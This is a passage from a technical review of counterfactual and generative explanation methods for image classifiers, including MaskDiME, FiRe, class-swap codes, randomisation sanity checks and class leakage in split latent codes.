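$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

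Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ the predicted noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the noise increases.

The estimate is quick but rough. When Guo and colleagues used it without other changes to add or remove smiles in images of faces, only 55.2% of the classifier's decisions flipped. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, was 95.76, compared with 3.17 for DiME. Multiplying the gradients by eight flipped every decision but left visible artefacts, and the FID was 15.94.

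MaskDiME solved most of this with masks. At every step, it computes how strongly the classifier's output responds to each pixel. It lets the noisy picture change only at the 5% or 10% of pixels with the strongest response, plus a small margin around them, and resets the rest to the original with matching noise. A second, smaller mask limits what changes in the clean picture. Because the method recomputes both masks at each step, the editable area can follow a mouth as it changes shape. The FID fell to 0.71, every decision still flipped, and the method ran more than 30 times as fast as DiME.

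Part of the improvement in FID comes from the masks, since most pixels in the new picture are copies of real ones. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and also report a split version of the score, which compares edited faces with a separate set of real faces, so copied pixels improve it less. MaskDiME scored 3.29 on this version and DiME 4.89, a much smaller difference than in standard FID. The edits' agreement with the classifier's saliency map is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because the masks come from the same kind of gradient as the map.

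MaskDiME's results on ImageNet are more impressive. It flipped at least 99.7% of the classifier's decisions when turning sorrel horses into zebras and back, cougars into cheetahs, and Persian cats into Egyptian cats. DiME flipped none in the same tests. However, RCSB, which confines its edits to a fixed region, produced more realistic pictures than MaskDiME on all three pairs. Guo and colleagues note that with many classes the gradients are noisy and can misplace the mask.

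#### FiRe

The same research group then dropped the gradual removal of noise. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, argue that it creates a conflict, because early steps are noisy enough to allow large changes but hard to confine, while late steps are easy to confine but allow little change. FiRe mixes the photograph with noise once, in proportions of 60% to 40%, and keeps that noise level throughout. It then repeats the update

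$$Z^{k+1}=M^k\odot\big(Z^k-\eta_k\nabla\mathcal{L}\big)+(1-M^k)\odot Z^0$$

where $Z^k$ is the noisy picture after $k$ updates, $\mathcal{L}$ a loss similar to DiME's, and $M^k$ a mask that is 1 where changes are allowed. The mask only ever grows, so a half-finished change in one place is not undone when the gradients move elsewhere. The step size $\eta_k$ shrinks as the classifier approaches the new class.

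After each update, a separately trained network turns the noisy picture into a clean one in a single pass, and a soft-edged mask blends the clean picture with the original. The process stops when the probability of the new class reaches 0.85, or after 15 updates. More than 99% of successful runs took ten updates or fewer.

| | DiME | MaskDiME | FiRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles: decisions flipped | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
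| Smiles: FID | 3.17 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Smiles: split FID | 4.89 | 3.29 | 3.14 |
| Smiles: facial attributes changed | 3.72 | 2.78 | 1.71 |
| Pacemakers in chest X-rays: decisions flipped | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Pacemakers in chest X-rays: FID | 51.7 | 22.0 | 17.4 |

FiRe's clearest gain is that it changes fewer other attributes, partly because it stops early. Without early stopping, on a set of sharper face pictures, the classifier's output moved a little further towards the new class, but FID rose from 1.98 to 3.47 and the number of changed attributes rose from 1.22 to 1.42. Class association embedding also limits changes to other attributes by stopping as soon as the predicted class flips.

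#### Direct edits and class swaps compared

FiRe produced 1,000 explanations in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. It took 0.38 seconds for each face of 128 by 128 pixels, while class association embedding took 0.025 seconds for a brain scan with four times as many pixels. The hardware differed, but a single pass through a decoder is bound to take less computation than repeated gradient steps. Both approaches need some training. FiRe's clean-image network took 8.5 to 20.4 hours to train for each image collection on four graphics cards. DiME and MaskDiME needed no training only because suitable diffusion models already existed, and a hospital with an unusual kind of scan might have to train one.

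Direct edits changed the classifier's answer almost 100% of the time, while class swaps gave the intended answer in 88.8% to 98.5% of cases, but these rates measure different things. The direct methods keep editing the image until the target classifier changes its answer, so a flip mainly shows that the search succeeded. A class swap normally doesn't use the classifier, so its flip rate tests whether the code carries over to that classifier. The near-perfect rates for direct edits do weaken one part of the local-trap argument, because gradient-guided searches can evidently reach the other class almost every time, although they may not take the shortest path.

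Direct edits also depend more closely on the classifier being explained. In the earlier example, one retinal classifier relies on haemorrhages and the other on the camera's rim. Their gradients point to different pixels, so MaskDiME or FiRe could remove only the feature that each classifier uses. A class swap trained on the data set's labels would remove both features in either case. The gradients also respond to the faint, non-robust patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, and the diffusion model may smooth those away or leave them in the image, where nobody would see them.

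## Do the codes describe the classifier or only its training data?

Xie and colleagues concluded that class-associated codes emulate the target classifier with high precision. Two experiments support this most directly. In the first, they used a random forest to predict the class of each test image from its eight-number code alone. They evaluated it with ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the codes, tests on the remaining tenth, and repeats until every code has been tested. In the second, they swapped the class-associated codes of test images from different classes and counted how often the target classifier gave the intended answer. They also ran both experiments on ICAM-reg.

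| Collection | Share of the largest class | Forest on codes: class association embedding | Forest on codes: ICAM-reg | Successful swaps: class association embedding | Successful swaps: ICAM-reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (OCT) | 25.0% | 95.6% | 59.6% | 92.3% | 60.0% |
| Brain scans 1 | 50.0% | 97.0% | 84.3% | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Brain scans 2 | 84.3% | 97.4% | 95.8% | 91.8% | 15.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 62.5% | 90.9% | 88.6% | 91.8% | 38.0% |
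| Faces | 50.1% | 96.4% | 88.0% | 98.5% | 82.2% |

The forest's accuracy shows that eight numbers hold most of the information about an image's class. It does not support even the weakest claim of faithfulness, agreement with the classifier's outputs, because the experiment doesn't use the target classifier. On the second set of brain scans, always guessing "tumour" would be right 84.3% of the time, so the forest's accuracy there is less impressive than it looks.

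The swaps involve the target classifier, so they support the weakest claim, but not the stronger claim that the codes identify the features that cause the classifier's decisions. A swap changes every class feature at once, so a classifier that relies on any one of them will change its output.

### The same results without a target classifier

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) is a useful control because it deliberately omits the target classifier. The method splits the code of a StyleGAN2 image generator into a common part, which two groups of images share, and a salient part, which is specific to one group. Swapping the salient parts turns an image of one group into an image of the other. Training uses only the images and their group membership.

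Using only the salient codes, a simple linear classifier recognised brain tumours with 95% accuracy and distinguished diabetic macular oedema from drusen with 97% to 98% accuracy. He and Gori then tested the swaps with a separate classifier trained on real images. It accepted 91% to 94% of the swapped brain scans, 98% of the swapped pictures of two kinds of white blood cell, and 86% to 88% of the swapped retinal scans. These figures are close to those of Xie and colleagues, although the data sets and judging classifiers differ. We should therefore expect any good model of the data to produce codes that classify accurately and swaps that succeed, whether or not it has captured anything about a particular classifier.

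He and Gori consider this independence an advantage. They argue that edits guided by a classifier reflect its shortcuts and misplaced confidence instead of the real differences between the groups. This is a good reason to leave the classifier out if a doctor wants to know how two diseases differ. But someone checking whether a classifier is safe to use needs to see its shortcuts, and a method that avoids them won't show them.

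Their experiments also show that codes can predict the class accurately even when many swaps fail. In an intermediate version of the method, the salient code predicted tumours with 92% accuracy, but only 64% of the swaps succeeded. ICAM-reg had a larger gap on the second set of brain scans, with 95.8% accuracy from the codes and 15.7% successful swaps. A code can contain the class without controlling what the decoder draws, for instance because class information leaks into the other code. ICAM-reg also learns its codes together with its own classification layer, and a ResNet-50 may classify the generated images differently from that layer. The swaps are therefore the harder test, and class association embedding clearly did better on them.

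A more informative experiment would use the images that the target classifier gets wrong. If diseased eyes that the classifier mistakes for normal have codes that lie among the normal codes, the codes follow the classifier, and if those codes lie among the diseased ones, they follow the labels. Average accuracy can't distinguish these cases, because a good classifier agrees with the labels on nearly every image.

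### Two classifiers with one code

Suppose every training picture shows either a red circle, labelled A, or a blue square, labelled B. One classifier uses only colour and another uses only shape. Both label every training picture correctly, so their labels can differ only on unfamiliar pictures. For example, the colour classifier labels a blue circle B, while the shape classifier labels it A.

Class association embedding learns from the pictures and their labels, so both classifiers get the same codes, apart from random variation between training runs. A class swap turns a red circle into a blue square, and both classifiers change their answer. Every swap succeeds and a forest trained on the codes makes no mistakes, even though the correct explanation is "colour" for one classifier and "shape" for the other.

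The target classifier still affects the saliency map through the weight on each step of the transition path. The two classifiers therefore get different maps if the colour changes before the shape, but the same map if colour and shape change together.

One could also replace the labels with the classifier's own predictions on the training images. Xie and colleagues define the class $y$ as the output of the black-box model, but they train the class head on the samples' classes. In this example the replacement changes nothing, because both classifiers' predictions match the labels. In practice it would usually change little, since large networks tend to fit nearly all their training labels.

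#### Putting the target classifier into training

Replacing the class head with the target classifier goes further, because the classifier then scores newly generated pictures, including blue circles. Whether this separates colour from shape depends on the realism loss. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the realism head assigns a 50% probability of being real to a familiar combination and 2% to an unfamiliar one, and each classifier assigns 99% probability to its answers. The decoder receives the individual code of a red circle and the class-associated code of a blue square. The table shows the sum of the adversarial and classification losses, equally weighted, for each picture the decoder might generate.

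| Picture drawn | Adversarial loss | Total with the colour classifier | Total with the shape classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Blue circle | 3.91 | 3.92 | 8.52 |
| Red square | 3.91 | 8.52 | 3.92 |
| Red circle | 0.69 | 5.30 | 5.30 |

The blue circle isolates the colour classifier's reason, because only the colour has changed. Its loss is 3.92, compared with 0.70 for the blue square, so training favours the blue square with either classifier. Both colour and shape therefore move into the class-associated code. This is an example of the building-block argument, in which the penalty on odd combinations groups features because they occur together in the data, not because the classifier uses them.

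The effect weakens if some training pictures show blue circles. The realism head is then less likely to reject them, and altering the shape does not help the decoder change the colour classifier's output. However, the decoder may still alter the shape, because little apart from the code's small size makes this less likely. Reducing the weight of the realism loss creates another problem, because the decoder could then produce the required classifier output with an adversarial pattern. Generative causal explanations involve a similar trade-off between realism and isolating what the classifier uses.

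### Generators that learn the classifier's biases

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, describe the same difficulty for methods that use a generative model to fill in missing parts of an image. These methods keep a set of pixels $S$ from the image $x$, fill in the rest many times, and average the classifier's answers:

$$\nu(S)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[f(y)\;\big|\;y_S=x_S\big]$$

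If the average stays close to the original answer, the pixels in $S$ appear to be enough for the decision.

Suppose a classifier recognises ships only by the water around them. A researcher keeps the ship, removes everything else and uses a generative model to fill the gap. The model was trained on pictures that show ships only on water, so it fills the gap with water. The classifier labels the result "ship", and the researcher wrongly concludes that it can recognise a ship from the ship itself. Wäldchen and colleagues give a similar example in which horse pictures carry a tag naming their source. A generator that has learned this association will add the tag to any picture of a horse, which hides the classifier's reliance on the tag alone. The biases that matter most are therefore the hardest to detect, because the classifier and the generator learned them from the same data.

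A class swap would wrongly remove the water along with the ship. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) makes a related objection to explainers that use an external encoder, because the encoder's biases may not match the target classifier's.

Filling the gap without regard to the rest of the image doesn't solve the problem, because it can create features the original image didn't contain. Wäldchen and colleagues take a black image, keep the pixels inside a cat-shaped outline and fill the rest with random noise. The result shows a black cat, which the classifier detects. A trained generator can capture the real correlations that independent noise ignores, but it may also preserve accidental ones.

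Wäldchen and colleagues avoid modelling the data by training a new classifier, Arthur, which sees only a small part of each image. One program, Merlin, chooses parts that should lead Arthur to the correct class, and another, Morgana, chooses parts that should lead it to a wrong one. Arthur can also answer "don't know". If Arthur is usually right with Merlin's choices and rarely gives a wrong class with Morgana's, they can prove a lower bound on how much information Merlin's choices carry about the class. But this guarantee applies to a classifier built for the purpose, so it doesn't help explain an existing one.

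### Counterfactual alignment

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, keep the generative model but use the classifier's gradients to decide what to change. They argue that a model that generates images from labels learns a representation of the data but doesn't capture the exact features a classifier uses, and that following the gradients does capture them. They train their autoencoder separately from any classifier, so it can serve as a common reference for several.

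Like Goldwasser and Hooker, they encode an image and follow a classifier's gradient through the decoder. They compute the gradient of a base classifier $f_b$ once, at the original code, and move against it in a straight line until the output has dropped by 0.6 or begins to rise again. They then show the new image to a different classifier, $f_1$, and divide its change in output by that of the base classifier:

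$$\text{relative change}=\frac{\Delta f_1}{\Delta f_b}$$

Each $\Delta$ is a classifier's output for the new image minus its output for the decoded original.

A value of 1 means the second classifier's output changed as much as the first one's. A value of 0 means it didn't change, and a negative value means it moved in the opposite direction. If removing a smile also lowers the output of an open-mouth classifier, the two classifiers probably share a feature. Both outputs come from decoded images, so ordinary reconstruction errors largely cancel out.

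#### Correlated in the data but not in the classifier

Cohen and colleagues applied this to 40 classifiers of facial attributes, using 400 images for each. Being male correlated strongly with having a big nose, both in the training labels and in the classifiers' predictions. Yet the relative change between the two classifiers was low, meaning that altering what one responded to hardly affected the other. For pointy noses and smiling, the correlation in the data was weak but the relative change was high, so the classifiers apparently introduced a connection that the labels did not contain.

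These results suggest that what occurs together in the data can be a poor guide to what a classifier uses. A class-associated code trained on labels of men and women would probably include nose size. Xie and colleagues' face swaps between those two classes changed beards, eye shadow, eyebrows, and the redness of lips and skin. The target classifier may use all or only some of these features. Using relative change to compare class swaps with edits that follow the target classifier's gradients could help show which. Features that only the class swaps change would probably reflect the data alone.

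In a test with a known answer, Cohen and colleagues biased a smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrow classifier to its output. As expected, for one example face, the relative change with the eyebrow classifier rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the eyebrows visibly changed in the counterfactual image. This was an easy test, however, because the same eyebrow classifier was used to create the bias and to detect it.

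They also examined classifiers of land birds and water birds whose training pictures tied each kind of bird to a background. The baseline model classified birds less well on test images that broke this link. Its relative change with a classifier of water backgrounds was 0.35, and its area under the curve, a measure of classification performance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.69. GroupDRO, a training method that focuses on the worst-performing group of images, reduced the relative change to 0.25 and raised the area under the curve to 0.92. Another method, Just Train Twice, did slightly worse than the baseline on both measures, with 0.42 and 0.65. The relative change was therefore higher in models with a lower area under the curve, which is an independent sign of dependence on the background, but this comparison covers only three models.

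Gradient guidance doesn't remove the generator's influence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the generator can limit which features it can change, and this can hide a shortcut. The autoencoder they used for the bird pictures was trained on a broad collection of photographs and had difficulty altering features of the birds. Two classifiers may also appear aligned because both use the same shortcut. For example, a cow classifier and a chicken classifier might both give lower scores to pictures of beaches. The face classifiers differed only in their last layer, which probably made shared features more likely.

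#### When agreement between classifiers is the goal

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) treats agreement between classifiers as a sign of fidelity. It calculates what share of the counterfactuals that flip the target classifier's prediction also flip that of a retrained copy. This is meant to exclude adversarial changes that exploit the weights of one network.

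That check is reasonable for detecting adversarial noise, but it can favour explanations that describe only the data. If the target classifier uses colour and the retrained copy happens to use shape, the blue square flips both classifiers' predictions, while the blue circle flips only the target's. The blue square then passes even though it changes shape, which the target ignores, and the blue circle fails even though it is the correct explanation.

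Another condition in the same work's definition of a faithful counterfactual works better here. The change should point in the direction to which the classifier's decision boundary is most sensitive, so the cosine of the angle between the two directions should be close to 1. Suppose we draw colour and shape as perpendicular axes of equal length. The blue circle changes only the colour, so its cosine for the colour classifier is 1. The blue square changes colour and shape equally, which lowers the cosine to 0.71.

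### Randomisation tests

A more direct way to test whether an explanation depends on the classifier is to destroy what the classifier has learned and produce the explanation again. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They ran the tests on saliency methods but designed them for any kind of explanation.

The weight-randomisation test replaces the network's weights with random values. One version starts at the output layer and works back towards the input, making a new explanation map after each layer. Another randomises a single layer at a time and keeps the others at their trained values. The researcher then measures how similar each new map is to the original. A map that stays the same can't depend on the weights, so it is useless for finding faults in the network.

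For the label-randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a method produces similar maps for this network and for one trained on the correct labels, it isn't explaining the relationship between images and labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces gradients back through the network, hardly changed when the weights became random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither the network nor its training data. Some results depended on the measure. For integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately when the comparison included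 whether each score was positive or negative. But the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, so a person looking at the maps could easily have missed the change.

Passing shows only that an explanation responds to the weights, which Nauta and colleagues describe as necessary but not sufficient for representing them correctly.

#### The criticism by Binder and colleagues

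Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the weight test to rank methods. Guided Backpropagation does badly on that test, but it outperformed several gradient methods in their experiments, which blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. They give two reasons why the results differ.

One is that noise scores well. A common measure of similarity between maps $A$ and $B$, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

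$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that returned random numbers would pass with an excellent score.

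The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do, and a faithful map should show this before and after randomisation. The problem is worse in networks with skip connections, which pass a layer's input around it unchanged. In a ResNet-34, many outputs still correlated with their original values after one layer was randomised. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but they object to treating a larger change in the explanation as a better result.

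#### What the tests would show here

Xie and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues as evidence that local explanations can be unstable, but report no randomisation test of their own method. Without such a test, we can still work out part of the answer from how the method operates. If the test were run, it would be best to randomise every layer, because the target classifiers are ResNet-50s, which have skip connections.

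When the codes are trained on labels, randomising the target classifier doesn't change the encoder, the decoder or any class swap. If the user decodes a reference image's code directly and subtracts the result from the original, the saliency map doesn't change either, so the method fails the randomisation test completely. If the user follows a transition path instead, where the path stops and how much each step counts can change, because both depend on the classifier.

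The earlier example of a transition path shows how small the effect might be. The three steps changed the lesion pixel by 10, 40 and 60, the layer-edge pixel by 2, 2 and 4, and the background pixel by 6, 1 and 0. With the trained classifier, their scores were 38.2, 2.4 and 0.6. If a random classifier's probability fell by 0.01 in each step over the same frames, the scores would be 1.1, 0.08 and 0.07. These are much smaller, but the pixels are in the same order, and a map scaled to its own maximum would still highlight the lesion. If the random classifier's probability instead fell, rose and fell by 0.01, the layer edge and the background would swap places, but the lesion would still rank first.

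The label test would give a different result. After shuffling the labels and retraining everything, including the codes, the codes can no longer separate the classes of new images, so the explanations should change considerably. An explainer that responds to the labels but hardly at all to the classifier's weights has learned about the data. If the target classifier replaces the class head, the weight test requires retraining the codes with a randomised classifier. The codes would then probably change too, but this would not show whether the original codes included features that the classifier ignores.

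*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) tested a generative explainer on six trained classifiers and, for comparison, an AlexNet with random weights. The explainer used gradient-guided diffusion to turn photographs of one class into another, for example a cheetah into a leopard. In the basic setting, the edits produced the desired answer 84% to 99% of the time for five of the trained classifiers, 45% of the time for the sixth, and never for the random network.

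That 0% doesn't show whether the explanations depend on the classifier. A random network's labels have nothing to do with leopards, so it would be unlikely to label even a perfect picture of a leopard "leopard". The edited pictures could be the same for both networks and still give this result. Applying the weight test properly requires comparing the pictures themselves.

### Measuring agreement on every class

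The explanation can also be randomised instead of the classifier. In 2026, Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, did this for explanations that describe an image through concepts such as a wheel or a patch of fur. Each concept is a direction in the network's last internal layer, and a number gives its importance for each class. Kumar and Ahuja call such an explanation faithful if a simple rule can recover the network's outputs from it. Their measure, SURF, multiplies the strength of each concept by its importance and adds the results for each class. One of its two error scores compares the resulting probabilities $\hat p_i$ with the network's own $p_i$ over all classes, averaged over images:

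$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lvert p_i-\hat p_i\rvert$$

In a made-up example, a retinal classifier gives a scan a probability of 0.60 for CNV, 0.35 for drusen, 0.04 for diabetic macular oedema and 0.01 for normal. An explanation that leads to 0.97 for CNV and 0.01 for each of the others matches the classifier's top class. Its error is still 0.37, mostly because it gives drusen, the classifier's second most likely class, 0.01 instead of 0.35.

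When Kumar and Ahuja kept the correct concepts but randomised their importances, the explanation still picked the network's top class 97.5% of the time, but its error score rose from 0 to 0.862. They then tested seven existing methods on a network that recognises objects, and none was faithful by their standard. The best method, a sparse autoencoder, matched the top class 99.2% of the time but had an error of 0.195.

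An older measure shows why the random forest results of Xie and colleagues call for caution. It trains a small neural network, with about a million parameters, to predict the outputs from the concepts. One version matched the top class 97.6% of the time when both concepts and importances were random, but only 9.0% of the time with the perfect explanation. A flexible model can make up for a poor explanation, so its accuracy partly measures the model. A random forest is also flexible, although this one receives much less information, only eight numbers.

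SURF covers only concepts in the last layer, so it can't be applied unchanged to codes from a separate encoder. The same principle would still give a stricter test than the forest. One could fit a linear rule from the eight numbers to the target classifier's probabilities and measure the error over all classes, including on images the classifier gets wrong. A low error would show that the rule closely matches the classifier's outputs, but not that the classifier computes them from the features in the code.

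### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, respond to this problem by removing the generative model. They object that it explains one black box with another, so users can't tell whether a change reflects the classifier or what the generator has learned about realistic images. They think someone auditing a classifier should look for an image close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other class, even if no doctor would find it plausible.

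Kelly and colleagues start with diseased images and a tool called ReX, which covers different combinations of patches and records which ones leave the classifier's answer unchanged. ReX repeats this with smaller patches to find a minimal set of pixels that still produces the diagnosis when everything else is covered. For an explanation to be "complete", covering those pixels in the original image must also change the diagnosis. The explanations are then stored for later use.

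1. Take an image that the classifier labels healthy, and find the most similar diseased image in the collection.
2. Look up the pixels that explain the diagnosis of the diseased image, and list their brightness values.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the centre of where those pixels lie in the diseased one. A doctor can also choose the location.
4. Move the pixels in the rectangle gradually towards the nearest values on the list, running the classifier after each step.
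5. If the answer doesn't change, try a larger rectangle. When it does change, smooth the edges of the edited area.

The search is deterministic and needs no training beyond the classifier's. Kelly and colleagues tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that existing classifiers had labelled negative, including some where the classifiers had missed disease. They counted a counterfactual as successful only if it changed the classifier's answer and stayed within a set distance of the original. With complete explanations, the method succeeded on 85% of the brain scans at a perceptual distance of 0.25, and on 67% of the skin images at a distance of 0.48. At these distances it did better than a GAN and a diffusion model, but both had higher success rates on the skin images when larger changes were allowed.

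The GAN's results illustrate generator bias well. Its edited images were much more alike than the originals, which suggests that it had learned one standard change and applied it to everybody. On the brain scans, none of its counterfactuals fell within the distance limit on two pixel-based measures, even though Kelly and colleagues had set that limit so that 99% of pairs of different scans fell within it. However, they trained the GAN on scans from only about 88 patients and used its default settings, so a better-trained generator might not fail in this way.

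The success rates are weak evidence of faithfulness, because adversarial examples also change the classifier's answer while staying close to the original image. A search over pixels would probably beat every method in the comparison. The stronger argument for the method is that it takes its brightness values from pixels that were enough for the classifier to diagnose disease in another image. However, ReX covers patches with a fixed value, usually black, so the classifier may be responding to an unnatural image. The collection must also include a wide enough range of disease, or the search will lack suitable values.

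The list also leaves out how the pixels were arranged. For the colour classifier from the earlier example, the method would take blue values from the nearest blue square and recolour part of the red circle until the classifier's answer changed. This would show that colour can change the answer while the circle keeps its shape, an explanation that class association embedding could not give. For the shape classifier, blue values would not help unless the recoloured rectangle altered the outline, and the search might return nothing.

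## Does class information stay behind in the individual code?

A class-associated code fully explains a decision only if it contains all the features that determine the class. Suppose the class-associated code of a scan with CNV captures the fluid under the retina, but a faint thickening of the layers above it stays in the individual code. Swapping the class-associated code then removes the fluid but leaves the thickening. If the target classifier relies on both, removing the fluid may be enough to change its prediction, and the user won't learn that the thickening also mattered.

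Leakage can also change what the class-associated code means without making the images look wrong. The class-associated code might only determine whether the decoder draws a lesion, while the individual code determines the lesion's shape and position. The distance between two patients' class-associated codes would then be a poor measure of how their diseases differ. Xie and colleagues combined one class-associated code with seven different retinas and got similar lesions, which counts against an extreme version of this.

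The individual code has 1.05 million numbers, which is ample room for class features, so only the losses can keep them out. In their work on tumour outlines, Xie and colleagues argue that the individual code has to learn the class-unrelated information because the decoder needs it to rebuild the image and the class-associated code is too small to hold it. This explains why the individual code contains class-unrelated information, but not why it should exclude class information.

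### Why a well-behaved distribution proves nothing

Many models with a split code try to keep class information out of the individual code by matching that code to a normal distribution. Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do (2026), in *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling*, prove that even a perfect match guarantees nothing about class information. In the simplest case, the individual code is a single number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with positive numbers for diseased eyes and negative numbers for healthy ones. Over all eyes, the codes follow the bell curve perfectly, so any measure of the mismatch is zero, even though the sign of the number always reveals the class. The proof extends this to any number of classes by cutting the bell curve into equally likely regions, one per class. A check on the overall distribution could not rule out such an arrangement, though Bach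 and colleagues don't claim that trained models arrange their codes this way.

They then ask what has to be true for a model to generate images of a chosen class $y$ by drawing a class code $c$ and an individual code $s$ independently. Let $q$ be the distribution of the codes that the encoder produces from real images, and $p$ the distribution from which the model draws new ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The total mismatch is

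$$M=\mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(c,s\mid y)\,\Vert\,p(c\mid y)\,p(s)\big)\big],$$

and it splits exactly into four parts, none of which can be negative:

$$M=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s)\Vert p(s)\big)+I(s;y)+\mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(c\mid y)\Vert p(c\mid y)\big)\big]+I(c;s\mid y)$$

Two invented examples show how the parts differ. In both, half of the eyes are diseased, the individual code records only whether the retina's layers bulge, and the model draws "bulge" half of the time. In the leaky example, the layers bulge in 90% of diseased eyes and 10% of normal ones, and within each class this doesn't depend on the class code. In the coupled example, the layers bulge in half of the eyes of each class, but the diseased eyes with bulging layers are exactly those whose class code records a large pocket of fluid.

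| Part of the mismatch | What it measures | Leaky example | Coupled example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(q(s)\Vert p(s))$ | Whether individual codes as a whole match the distribution the model draws from | 0 | 0 |
| $I(s;y)$ | Leakage: how much the individual code reveals about the class | 0.37 nats | 0 |
| $\mathbb{E}_y[\mathrm{KL}(q(c\mid y)\Vert p(c\mid y))]$ | Whether the class codes of each class match the distribution the model draws from | 0 | 0 |
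| $I(c;s\mid y)$ | Whether the two codes depend on each other within a class | 0 | 0.35 nats |

In the leaky example, someone who knew only the individual code could guess the class correctly 90% of the time, but the usual check on the overall distribution doesn't detect the problem. Removing leakage is necessary but not sufficient, as the coupled example shows. There, the individual code contains no information about the class, but if the model draws the codes of a diseased eye independently, half of the pairs combine a large pocket with flat layers or a small pocket with bulging layers, and the decoder was not trained on such pairs.

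A class swap uses the codes of real images instead of random draws, so it avoids the two mismatches with the model's own distributions. Leakage and dependence within a class can still affect the swap.

The formula describes codes, and the decoder may make their mismatch harmless. Bach and colleagues show that decoding can never increase the mismatch, but it can reduce it, for instance if the decoder ignores the part of the individual code that contains the class. One therefore needs to test both what the code contains and how the decoder uses it.

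### Probes and swaps on digits

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a code. Bach and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise handwritten digits from the codes of five models, using 80% of 2,048 test images for training and the rest for evaluation. The probes were right 74% to 100% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Four of the five models have an undivided code, and their training wasn't designed to keep the digit out of it. The probe's accuracy on these models, 74% to 93%, shows that a roughly bell-shaped code can contain a lot of class information, but not that a split has failed. The fifth model, F-CS-WAE, splits its code into 64 numbers for the class and 128 for everything else. It leaked the most, with the probe identifying the digit from the 128 numbers 100% of the time.

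The decoder also used the class information in the individual code. Bach and colleagues combined the class code of one digit with the individual code of another, 100 times for each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits. A separate classifier assigned 96.5% of the resulting images to the digit that supplied the *individual* code. The class code had almost no influence on which digit appeared, even though grouping the images by that code recovered the true digits with 99.15% accuracy. When the model drew new individual codes at random, only 16% of its images showed the requested digit, and the rest were mostly clean, legible pictures of other digits.

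One objection is that the decoder had only received pairs of codes from the same image, so a mixed pair might confuse it even if no class information had leaked into the individual code. To check this, Bach and colleagues gradually moved the individual code from that of a right digit to that of a wrong digit. The decoded digit changed about 38% of the way along, well before the pair was as unusual as a full swap. They accept that this doesn't fully answer the objection, since the swapped pairs did lie further from the training pairs.

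They also varied the design of F-CS-WAE in six ways, one at a time. The probe's accuracy never fell below 92.6% on digits or 44.0% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Shrinking the individual code had the largest effect, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.9% to 44.0%. This is a reason for concern about class association embedding, which has a far larger individual code, although a smaller code may leak less simply because it holds less information of every kind.

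None of these models uses class association embedding, which trains on cross-class swaps and penalises every one that shows the wrong class. F-CS-WAE's decoder was never trained on such swaps. Swaps made with class association embedding usually succeed on test images, so its decoder clearly doesn't take the class mainly from the individual code. The experiments show that leakage can escape the usual checks, but they do not measure how much there is in a model trained with swaps.

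### Removing the leak or teaching the decoder to ignore it

One remedy is to match the individual codes of each class to the bell curve separately, so that no class can occupy its own region. For F-CS-WAE, this reduced the probe's accuracy on digits from 100% to 42.6% and raised the share of correctly generated digits from 16% to 66%. Gradient reversal, which trains the encoder against a classifier much as ICAM's content discriminator does, reduced the probe's accuracy more, to 21%.

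Neither remedy reduced the dependence between the two codes within a class. Bach and colleagues estimated this dependence by comparing real pairs of codes with pairs shuffled within a class, and the estimate stayed at about 0.004. Penalizing the dependence directly lowered the estimate to 0.0016, but the probe could still recover 40% of the digits.

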